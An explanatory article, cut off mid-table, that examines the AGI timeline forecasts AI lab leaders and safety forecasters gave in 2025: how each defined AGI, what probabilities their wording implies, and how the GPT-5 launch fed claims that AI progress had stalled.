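# What AI Lab Leaders Said in 2025 About When AGI Would Arrive, and What Became of Their Dates

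## Who made the predictions, and what they meant by AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The physicist Mark Gubrud was among the first to use the phrase, in a 1997 article, and the researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised it in the early 2000s (Goldman 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, Fortune). It stayed a fringe term for years. By 2025 the heads of the largest AI companies were using it, or a substitute of their own, in interviews, essays and advice to governments, and were predicting when it would arrive, some as early as 2025 or 2026.

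In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many observers found only a little better than earlier models. Much of the press concluded that AI progress had stalled, which contradicted what AI company leaders had been forecasting all year.

Seven people made most of the forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, co-founded the company, which makes the Claude models, with Jack Clark and others. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, heads Google DeepMind, which he co-founded with Shane Legg, now its chief AGI scientist. Elon Musk started xAI in March 2023 to build AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, committed his company to "building full general intelligence" for its own products. These people see unreleased models before the public does. What they say about the future also helps them raise money. Goldman notes that talk of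 AGI helped OpenAI bring in billions.

A much smaller group publishes AI forecasts out of concern about the risks. The best known organization in this group is the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who has topped the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might arrive. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a long examination of Anthropic's date. These safety forecasters differ from the executives mostly in that they write down numbers.

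### Event, date and probability

A timeline claim consists of an event, a date and a probability. If the speaker leaves one of them vague, nobody can say later whether the claim came true.

Forecasts can depend heavily on how AGI is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median answer for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also shifted a great deal depending on whether respondents gave the chance of a milestone by a given year or the year at which a given chance would be reached. Even a careful description of the machine can leave unclear whether a forecast refers to building it or releasing it, since a company might keep it in-house for months. Greenblatt reads Anthropic's forecast as a claim about what will exist, with no promise of release.

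The dates are imprecise too. "Early 2027" could mean the first third of the year or, charitably, the first half, so Greenblatt proposed calling Anthropic's forecast false at the start of July 2027 if AI systems are obviously not capable enough by then.

Speakers drop the probability from a prediction more often than any other part, and Anthropic's own documents provide an example. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that what he calls powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a summary of its advice to the White House on AI policy, which cited the essay for a stronger claim that the essay does not contain: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The full submission to the White House used weaker wording than the summary, describing systems that "could emerge as soon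 as late 2026 or 2027".

Greenblatt, who spotted the mismatch for Redwood Research, takes "we expect" to mean a probability above 50% and "could" to mean something more like 25%. He settled on 50% as his working interpretation. If no such system exists by mid-2027, that would be mild evidence against the forecaster's judgement under the 50% reading. Under the 25% reading it would be the likely result, and the forecaster would have little to explain. A forecaster who had said 90% would have a serious problem. Greenblatt also pointed to a line in the submission that sounds far more confident, "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which would put the event before January 2029 with a probability of perhaps 80%.

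"It could arrive by 2027" and "we expect it by 2027" are different forecasts, even though the event and date are the same. The headline "AGI by 2027" could describe either.

### What each speaker would count as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on paid work, but two of its words are vague. "Most" lets a system fail at a large minority of jobs, and "humans" might mean the average worker or the specialist who holds the job. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses an even looser description, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. The definition mattered commercially because, under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main backer, a declaration by OpenAI's board that it had achieved AGI would restrict Microsoft's access to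 later technology.

Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype. His "powerful AI" is a model with six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing, so that it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), and with more skill than the most capable humans.
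- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them alone, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or join forces on one, as people do.

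Amodei summarizes his definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Anthropic's version for the White House was a little easier to meet. It listed four properties, left out the millions of copies and their speed, and required intellect "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel winners.

The six properties still leave room for argument about whether a given system qualifies, so Greenblatt translated them into three things the system should be able to do. It should be able to carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would. It should be able to take over nearly all the remote scientific work of any single company or laboratory in most fields. And it should be able to do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies running to cover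 perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America. He expects the first to be the easiest to judge, at least for staff at the AI companies, while the other two could be messier and take longer to settle.

Hassabis has consistently set a high bar for AGI. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*, he defines it as a system able to "exhibit all the complicated capabilities that humans can". In an interview covered in Heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he stressed the scope, saying "And I mean all", and warned against using AGI as a marketing term. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, quotes two further requirements. One is consistency, because present systems are excellent at some tasks and oddly weak at others. The other is invention, so playing Go at world-champion level is not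 enough. He asks whether a system could have invented Go, or arrived at relativity from the information Einstein had.

Legg, his co-founder, uses a much less demanding definition. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told Patel that AGI is a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do". He said no single test would be decisive. He would want a broad set of tests, and once the machine had passed them, he would invite people to look for an ordinary mental task it still failed. If they tried hard and found none, he would say that AGI had probably arrived. He later called this level "minimal AGI" in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. The next level is full AGI, which covers the whole human range, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and the level above that is superintelligence.

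The AI Futures Project avoids using "AGI" on its own where it can. Its working definition is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's model of AI progress, TED-AI comes after two other milestones, the Automated Coder, which could replace an AI project's entire coding staff, and the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace its human researchers as well.

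| Definition | Skill compared with | Range of tasks | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | A typical person | Cognitive tasks most people can do | No gap that determined testers can find |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | High autonomy |
| AI Futures Project's TED-AI | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None |
| Hassabis's AGI | The best of human thought | All cognitive abilities | Consistency, original scientific ideas |
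| Amodei's powerful AI | Better than Nobel winners | Most relevant fields, all work done through a computer | Weeks of independent work, millions of fast copies |

Minimal AGI is the least demanding of these definitions, and powerful AI, read literally, is the most demanding. The order in between is only approximate. A system that beat professionals at 60% of paid work but was hopeless at the rest would satisfy OpenAI's charter and fail Legg's test. Hassabis is stricter about weak spots than Amodei, who lets his system fall short in some fields. Greenblatt reads powerful AI as less demanding than its literal definition, placing it about halfway between an AI that outclasses every human AI researcher and one that outclasses every human remote worker. On that reading, TED-AI may be harder to reach.

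DeepMind founders Legg and Hassabis roughly agreed on timing, though their dates sound years apart because they defined AGI differently. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that, which points to 2031 to 2034. Hassabis, speaking in 2025 of something close to full AGI, said five to ten years, or about 2030 to 2035. Amodei expected a machine at least as powerful several years earlier than Hassabis did, so those two disagreed about the speed of progress.

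### Medians, modes and time horizons

Forecasters who state probabilities often reduce them to a single year, commonly the median or the mode. The median is the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. In AI forecasts the mode usually comes before the median, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but might take many decades, and the chance of a very late arrival pushes the median later.

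In 2011 Legg published a forecast for human-level AGI that could have produced a headline with any of three dates, depending on whether it reported the mode, median or mean. He described the forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right-hand tail, with its mode at 2025 and its mean, or average, at 2028. The median of such a curve is the cube root of the mean squared times the mode. Counting in years from 2011, that is the cube root of 17 × 17 × 14, or about 16 years, which puts the median in 2027. Talking to Patel more than a decade later, Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He predicted that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, and answered in advance, "Come on, I said 50% chance."

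Newspapers confused modes with medians when they covered *AI 2027*. The year in the scenario's title was a modal guess, meaning the single most likely year. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). After the group published a new model in December 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings. They also presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, although the default settings were Lifland's, and his dates run later. Both errors made the forecasts seem to have moved back further than they had.

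Most forecasters extrapolate from a measure called the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% horizon. It also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. In January 2026 Amodei cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of about four hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The model itself may finish much sooner.

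When Greenblatt extended METR's trend to the end of 2026, he got a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% reliability but only about 3 hours at 80%. He also halved METR's numbers to estimate how models would do on an AI company's own engineering work, because METR's human times come from contractors working on METR's tasks, not from a company's engineers working on their own. He described that factor of 0.5 as a guess. The AI Futures Project starts from the same METR trend and must also guess the time horizon at which a model would count as an Automated Coder.

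## January to July 2025: the dates lab leaders gave

From January to July 2025, most of the lab leaders who gave a year for AGI's arrival chose one between 2025 and 2030. The main exception was Hassabis, who said 2030 to 2035. Amodei gave more dates than anyone else and hedged them differently almost every time.

### Altman's two essays and a conference talk

Altman had given two dates before 2025 began. In a September 2024 blog post, quoted in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024), he called it "possible" that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would arrive in a few thousand days. Two thousand days from that post is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. Late in 2024, according to Goldman, he told a video podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator that AGI might come in 2025.

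On 5 January, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The essay gives no date for AGI, as VentureBeat (2025) noted the next day. Altman was confident about the method, but a company that knows how to build something may still need many years and a great deal of money to do it.

Reporters also differed in how they defined what he was confident of building. VentureBeat used OpenAI's looser description, and Time used the definition in the company's charter. Fortune (2025) described AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, which is much harder than doing most paid work.

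The only dated forecast in Altman's essay was that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "may" join the workforce in 2025. In a Bloomberg Businessweek interview published at about the same time, he said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends in January 2029. This forecast included an event, a date and a rough probability of more than half, although he defined the event loosely.

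OpenAI staff had been posting teasers about new reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and some fans took these to mean that the company already had AGI. By 20 January, Fortune reported, Altman was telling fans to lower their expectations.

In June Sam Altman spoke at a conference run by the data company Snowflake, alongside its chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy. "I think mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter," he said, according to AI Magazine (2025). He said that people define the term differently, and that the same person's definition often changes. He thought that if people in 2020, just before OpenAI launched GPT-3, could have seen the ChatGPT of 2025, most would have called it AGI "for sure".

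He then said that whether people "declare AGI victory in 2026 or 2028", or declare superintelligence in 2028, 2030 or 2032, was "way less important than this one long, beautiful, shockingly smooth exponential", according to AI Magazine. He gave these years as illustrations, without probabilities, but they suggest the range he found plausible. AGI in 2026 to 2028 fits what he had told Bloomberg, and superintelligence in 2028 to 2032 overlaps the few thousand days he had mentioned the previous September. His sense of the timing seems to have changed little in nine months, except that he now allowed for superintelligence a bit earlier.

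His one firm claim in the talk was that the yearly rate of progress of the past five years should continue for at least the next five, "probably well beyond". Anyone can check that claim without agreeing on what AGI means. Ramaswamy agreed with him about the term. He thought anyone shown the systems of 2030 would call them AGI, but added that people in 2020 would have said the same about the systems of 2025.

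The same month, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He used the term AGI only once in the essay, when he asked readers to think how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020. He described OpenAI as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company." The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularize the word "singularity" with a 2005 book, in which he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045, according to Fortune (2026).

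He gave dates for particular abilities instead, and was less certain about each later year. He wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had already arrived in 2025, that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called this a bold prediction, "modulo the 'may'". Dates for particular abilities are easier to check than a date for AGI, but people can still argue for a long time over whether an insight is novel.

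He also gave a reason to expect faster progress. AI was already helping researchers do AI research, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said progress would speed up if researchers could do ten years' work in a year or a month, but he didn't say when that would happen.

### Amodei from Davos to Washington

In January Amodei gave the Wall Street Journal an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to TweakTown's *AI could surpass 'almost all humans at almost everything'*, he was "relatively confident" that models would be better than almost all humans at almost everything in the next two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. Windows Central printed a longer passage, in which he sounded less sure. He didn't know "if it'll be 2027", and thought it could plausibly take longer, though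 not "a whole bunch longer". He said AI that beat all humans at everything, including robotics, would come later.

Press coverage mostly led with Amodei's estimate of two to three years. The Express Tribune (2025) also changed what he had predicted, reporting that AI models might soon outperform people in nearly all economically valuable work. That wording is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI but fairly far from Amodei's words in the passage the newspaper quoted.

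Amodei sounded firmer in writing. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, also from January, he argued that limits on chip sales to China had become more important because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had come close to the best American models in some respects at lower cost. In a passage that AI for Less Suffering quotes, he wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

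"Most likely" may mean that the chance of such AI by the end of 2027 is above 50%, or only that 2026 and 2027 are more likely than any other pair of years. In the second case, the chance could be 35%, with the rest spread over the following decades.

After governments and AI companies met in Paris in February for the AI Action Summit, Anthropic complained that the meeting had lacked urgency. It wrote that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". This forecast is more useful than most because it has both an early date and a late one. The wording suggests less than an even chance by the end of 2027 and something like 95% by the end of 2030.

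On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) sent its recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for advice on an AI action plan. On the first page, Anthropic stated without hedging that powerful AI would arrive during the Trump Administration. After defining powerful AI, it used the weaker phrase "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a blog post summarizing the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

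The blog post made the submission's forecast stronger in three ways. It changed "could" to "will", dropped "as soon as", which marks the earliest plausible date, and narrowed "2027" to "early 2027", which cut most of a year from the window. Read literally, the blog post claims that powerful AI will arrive within a window of about eight months, which is harder to get right than a claim that it will arrive by some date. Most readers sensibly take it to mean that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027.

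Anthropic's submission based its date on research trajectories and referred readers to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for a fuller discussion, while the blog post credited the date to the essay. But Amodei had deliberately left timing aside in the essay. After one hedged sentence about dates, he asked readers to assume that powerful AI would come "reasonably soon" so that he could discuss the five to ten years after it. When the essay came out, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* concluded that he was effectively admitting he had no clear timeline.

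The change may have been just a careless summary. But the blog post's sentence is the easiest to quote, and Greenblatt later tested that version of the forecast.

### The reasoning behind Amodei's date

Amodei explained his thinking most fully in March, shortly after the submission, in an interview before an audience in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He also predicted there that AI would soon write 90% of code.

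Amodei's argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that AI systems get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when developers train fairly simple algorithms with more computing power and data. He said that he and the OpenAI colleagues who later founded Anthropic with him were among the first to recognize this, in 2019 and 2020. Models then could barely write a coherent paragraph. The group predicted that within five years models would help people write code, talk like people and earn billions of dollars. He said critics thought this was absurd, but the prediction came true.

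He then extended the same trend by "another two years, three years, maybe four years". By then, he expected models to be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take "days, weeks, months".

He attributes the trend to two rates. As methods improve, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls to roughly a quarter each year. Companies have responded by spending roughly ten times more each year on their best models. If the two effects multiply, each year's best model benefits from the equivalent of about forty times as much computation as the previous year's.

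Amodei's argument gives a reason to expect that models will keep improving, but it does not show how much a model of March 2025 would have to improve to match a Nobel Prize winner. He relied on his judgement for that. Somebody could accept both of his rates and still think that the remaining improvement would take ten years. Safety forecasters have a similar problem when they extend METR's time horizon.

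A questioner from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, asked Amodei what would happen if developers ran out of training data around 2030. He replied that reasoning models need less new data because they can learn from their own attempts at a problem. He added that even if data did run out in 2030, models might already have reached "the genius level" after two or three more years on the trend. He now considered data a much less likely obstacle than he had a year or two earlier.

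Asked for the three things most likely to stop progress, he first named an interruption to the supply of AI chips, for instance because of a war over the territory where manufacturers make them. The second was a stock market shock, if investors lost faith and companies could no longer raise money. The third, and the only technical problem with AI, was that he and the rest of the field might be wrong about how widely the new kind of learning would apply.

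He also acknowledged that he might be wrong. "I would say I'm maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence," he said. He told the audience that the technology might stop improving, either then or within a few months, and that people would then "spend the next ten years laughing at me". Later in the evening he said he might be "high on my own supply".

### What "could", "expect" and "will" imply

In spring 2025, Amodei said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that powerful AI would arrive in two, three or maybe four years. That means he was about 75% confident that it would arrive by March 2029. The percentage is the most useful number he gave that spring, because it helps us work out which of Anthropic's wordings he could have meant.

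If he thought each of the three answers equally likely, the 75% implies a 25% chance by March 2027, 50% by March 2028 and 75% by March 2029. "We expect" implies a chance above 50% by March 2027, which would require more than two thirds of the 75% to fall in the first two years. That fits badly with someone who lists two years, then three, then "maybe" four. Putting less weight on the fourth year helps a little, since a split of 40%, 40% and 20% raises the chance by March 2027 to 30%.

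These figures are rough, and Amodei was speaking off the cuff. But they fit most of what he and Anthropic wrote around then:

- "Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" matches a chance of about 25%, which is also how Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, reads the word "could".
- "Possibly by 2026 or 2027" matches a chance somewhat below half by the end of 2027.
- "Will be built during this Administration" is too strong if taken literally, but it matches a forecaster who thinks the chance by January 2029 is somewhat over 70% and rounds up in a letter to the government.

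The Davos interview is a little more aggressive. "Relatively confident" of two to three years suggests 60% or more by January 2028, compared with a little under 50% on the even split. "Most likely to happen in 2026-2027" fits if he meant the likeliest pair of years, but is too strong if he meant a clear majority. The blog post fits least well. On this evidence, Anthropic's real forecast for early 2027 was probably closer to 25% than 50%. Greenblatt's working figure of 50% takes the company's published statements at face value, which is fair.

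Anthropic's February forecast is hard to reconcile with the one Amodei gave in March. In February the company was almost certain that the country of geniuses would arrive by 2030. In March Amodei put the chance that he was wrong at 20% to 30%, giving the example that the technology might stop where it was. If progress stopped in 2025, powerful AI would be very unlikely to arrive by 2030. Both statements can be right only if he thought most of the ways he could be wrong were short delays. The March forecast is more cautious, and it leaves a substantial chance that powerful AI takes well over five years.

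The near date may have been a sales pitch, since it made Anthropic's requests in the submission sound urgent. The company wanted tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, when it projected that training a single frontier model would require about five gigawatts. But if Anthropic had only wanted to create urgency, a vague date would have worked better, because a specific one can fail publicly within two years. The requests also make sense on the weaker reading, since a 25% chance of such a powerful technology within two years would be reason enough for a government to start preparing.

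### Hassabis, Musk and Meta

Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away. Lockwood, who lists such predictions on his website, records him as saying that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035, so a finished system could come later. He gave no probability, but if he meant the window to cover most of the likely outcomes, his median would be around 2032 or 2033. Goldman also quotes him telling reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI, which sounds much sooner, though someone who has worked on AGI for fifteen years could easily say that about 2032. The chief executive of Baidu, the Chinese search company, was more cautious than Hassabis, and Lockwood's list has him putting AGI more than ten years away.

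Musk gave the earliest date. Goldman reported that he said AGI might come as soon as 2025 or 2026. This commits him to little, because "as soon as" gives only the early end of a range. Someone who thought AGI had a 20% chance of arriving in 2026 could have said the same.

By July Zuckerberg was calling his goal superintelligence, and at the end of that month he published a short letter saying that developing it was now in sight. He gave no date, so no later event could prove the claim wrong.

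Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the best known sceptic at any of these companies. A winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, he had argued for years that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, would not reach human-level intelligence however large they became. He thought human-level AI was possible but would need systems that learn how the physical world works. He disagreed with Amodei about the date because he thought the trend Amodei was extending would not lead to powerful AI at all.

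Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who no longer ran an AI lab, said in an April talk that AGI would come "within three to five years", which meant between 2028 and 2030. His dates fell between Altman's and Hassabis's.

### Who disagreed about speed, and who about definitions

Amodei and Hassabis disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly arrive by 2030, while Hassabis thought AGI would arrive in about 2030 at the earliest. Hassabis's demand for consistency explains a little of this gap, since a brilliant but inconsistent system in 2028 might meet only Amodei's definition. But powerful AI would come close to passing Hassabis's test of original invention, and he evidently didn't expect such a system by 2027.

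Altman gave 2026 or 2028 for AGI, and Amodei gave 2026 or 2027 for "powerful AI," a considerably more capable system. Lockwood treats Amodei's date as a forecast of superintelligence, though Amodei used a different term. On that reading, Amodei expected superintelligence one to six years before Altman, who gave 2028 to 2032. If powerful AI instead falls somewhere between Altman's AGI and his superintelligence, the two nearly agreed. Most of the apparent difference between them is probably definitional, though Amodei expected faster progress.

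Altman's and Hassabis's forecasts were closer than they looked. Their dates for AGI are two to nine years apart, but Hassabis defined AGI so strictly that Altman might well call a system that met that definition superintelligence. Altman's range for superintelligence and Hassabis's range for AGI overlap from 2030 to 2032.

Musk's forecast of AGI for 2025 or 2026 could be reckless or fairly modest, depending on the definition of AGI. It had already come true by Altman's test, in which a person from 2020 would call ChatGPT AGI.

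The table lists the statements roughly in order. Where the speaker gave no number, the last column gives an estimate based on the wording, with "could" read as about 25% and "expect" as over 50%.

| Speaker and occasion (2025) | Event | Date given | Hedge | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, *Reflections*, 5 January | AGI | None | "confident" about the method | None for any date |
| Altman, Bloomberg Businessweek, January | AGI | By January 2029 | "probably" | Over 50% |
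| Amodei, Davos, January | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | January 2027 to January 2028 | "relatively confident", but unsure of 2027 | 60% or more by January 2028 |
| Amodei, essay on DeepSeek, January | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 | "most likely" | 35% to over 50% by end of 2027 |
| Anthropic, Paris statement, February | Country of geniuses in a datacenter | By 2026 or 2027; by 2030 | "possibly"; "almost certainly" | Under 50%; about 95% |
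| Anthropic, White House submission, 6 March | Powerful AI | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | "could" | About 25% |
| Anthropic, same submission | Powerful AI | By January 2029 | "will be built" | 70% to 80%, higher if literal |
| Anthropic, blog post, March | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "we expect" | Over 50% |
| Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations, March | AI as intelligent as Nobel winners in many fields, able to do any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 | "maybe 70 or 80 percent" | 70% to 80% by March 2029 |
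| Schmidt, talk, April | AGI | 2028–2030 | None | Unclear |
| Altman, Snowflake conference, June | AGI; superintelligence | 2026 or 2028; 2028, 2030 or 2032 | Years given as examples | None |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*, June | AI with novel insights; robots doing real-world tasks | 2026; 2027 | "will likely"; "may" | Over 50%; under 50% |
| Zuckerberg, letter, July | Superintelligence | None | "in sight" | None for any date |
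| Hassabis, interviews | AGI starting to emerge | 2030–2035 | None | Unclear |
| Musk, as reported by Goldman | AGI | 2025 or 2026 | "as soon as" | Perhaps 25% or less |

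## August and September 2025: GPT-5 and the claim that progress had stalled

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and Altman had spent much of the wait raising expectations. He called GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever have to use again" and said with "a high degree of scientific certainty" that its successor would be smarter, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*. The day before the launch, he told reporters that using GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" and described it as a "significant step" towards AGI, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*.

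The wait was long partly because an earlier attempt had fallen short. By spring 2024 Altman was telling employees that the company's next big model, code-named Orion, would be significantly better than GPT-4. By autumn it was clear that Orion improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The Information reported this at the time, and the computer scientist Cal Newport built on its reporting in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a New Yorker column of 12 August 2025 that gives the fullest press account of the claim that progress had stalled.

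Unlike GPT-4, GPT-5 combined two models in one system, according to *AISN #61*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter. One was quick, roughly an improved GPT-4o, and the other was a slower reasoning model in the style of OpenAI's o3. Software called a router chose which model answered each question. To spare people from choosing among a long menu of confusingly named models, OpenAI made GPT-5 the only option in ChatGPT, without warning. The router failed at launch, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. A faulty router can send hard questions to the weaker model, so some of the first reviewers may have judged GPT-5 by that model's answers.

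Many users were angrier about losing GPT-4o, whose manner they found warmer. "I literally lost my only friend overnight," one wrote on Reddit. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. A week after the launch, Altman told reporters over dinner that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). He also said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them, which nobody outside the company could check.

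The part of the backlash that came from people who wanted GPT-4o back is very weak evidence about AI progress, because they preferred an older, less capable model for its personality. For people who had never paid for ChatGPT, the launch was a bigger improvement than the headlines suggested, since it gave them a reasoning model for the first time.

There was better reason to be disappointed by the test scores. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford compared them with those of rival models at launch. GPT-5 was about level with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on a set of PhD-level science questions, and it did not beat Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test abstract reasoning. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, its improvement was roughly in line with the existing trend. Wildeford assumed that OpenAI had stopped pursuing a big leap in intelligence.

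### The case for a stall

Newport's argument starts with the scaling laws, on which Amodei had based his forecast. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm that language models keep improving as developers enlarge them and train them on more text in the stage called pretraining. Then Orion disappointed, and Grok 3 failed to pull clearly ahead of its competitors, although Musk's xAI had trained it on 100,000 advanced chips with many times the computation reportedly behind GPT-4.

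According to Newport, the companies responded by improving models after pretraining. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make models better at particular kinds of task, and they let models spend more computation on each hard question. He compares this to tuning a car when the factory can no longer supply a better one. He sees GPT-5 as mostly a collection of such refinements, with gains in programming that are real but incremental, whereas GPT-4 was obviously better than GPT-3.

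He also doubts that the reasoning models reason in any general way. In June researchers at Apple found that the models' performance on puzzles fell to zero once the puzzles passed a modest level of complexity. In August a group at Arizona State University called the models' reasoning "a brittle mirage" that fails on problems unlike those in training. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, told Newport that he did not hear many companies saying the 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than the 2024 ones.

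The University of Edinburgh's essay *GPT-5*, first published in The Conversation, made an academic version of the argument a day before Newport's column. It identifies the router as the main technical novelty. It notes that OpenAI claimed no new algorithms or training data for the reasoning model, and speculates that the company may just be querying existing models repeatedly. It concludes that OpenAI's emphasis on routing "may well be an admission" that language models cannot improve enough to deliver AGI.

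By late August, news coverage was linking the claim to other bad news about AI. An NPR programme of 23 August, carried by NSPR (2025), discussed the disappointment over GPT-5 alongside an MIT report on the poor returns from AI at work and Altman's remark that investors were overexcited. The presenter opened by asking whether AI had hit a ceiling, reading from an introduction that ChatGPT had written. But poor returns and overexcited investors do not show that progress had stalled, because companies can fail to profit from a quickly improving tool and investors can overpay for one.

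Without these additions, the stall claim has three parts: scaling up pretraining brings less improvement than it used to, users find new models hardly better than the last ones, and the products are too unreliable to do the work their makers promise. Each of these could be true without the other two.

### What the measurements showed

The best evidence on pretraining came from Orion and Grok 3, which both predated GPT-5. GPT-5 adds almost no evidence because, by Newport's own account, OpenAI had not tried to make a much larger model. Altman told reporters that scaling laws "absolutely" still held and that order-of-magnitude gains lay ahead, though they would take an "eyewatering" amount of computation. But he had an interest in saying so and gave no figures.

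Weaker returns to pretraining would matter for AGI dates only if nothing else made up the difference. Amodei's forecast already relied on reinforcement learning, and in March he had named its narrowness as the main technical risk to his date. He and Newport therefore agreed that the question was whether reinforcement learning could work beyond narrow tasks, though Newport thought the Apple and Arizona results had largely settled it.

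How large GPT-5's gains appear depends on what it is compared with. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argued that the press had compared GPT-5 with rivals a few weeks or months old, and GPT-4 with much older technology. A New Scientist writer had reported that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked him for examples, he gave two, including HumanEval, a programming test on which GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

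A score already at 67% cannot rise by another 67 points. Counting errors instead makes GPT-5's gain the larger one, since GPT-4 cut GPT-3's failures to a third and GPT-5 cut GPT-4's to a fifth. Neither count is obviously the right one, which is why so many people turned to METR's time horizon, a measure with no maximum score. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives both the estimates METR made during 2025 and the revised ones from January 2026, which use a larger set of tasks. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

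| Model | 50% horizon, 2025 estimate (minutes) | 50% horizon, January 2026 estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
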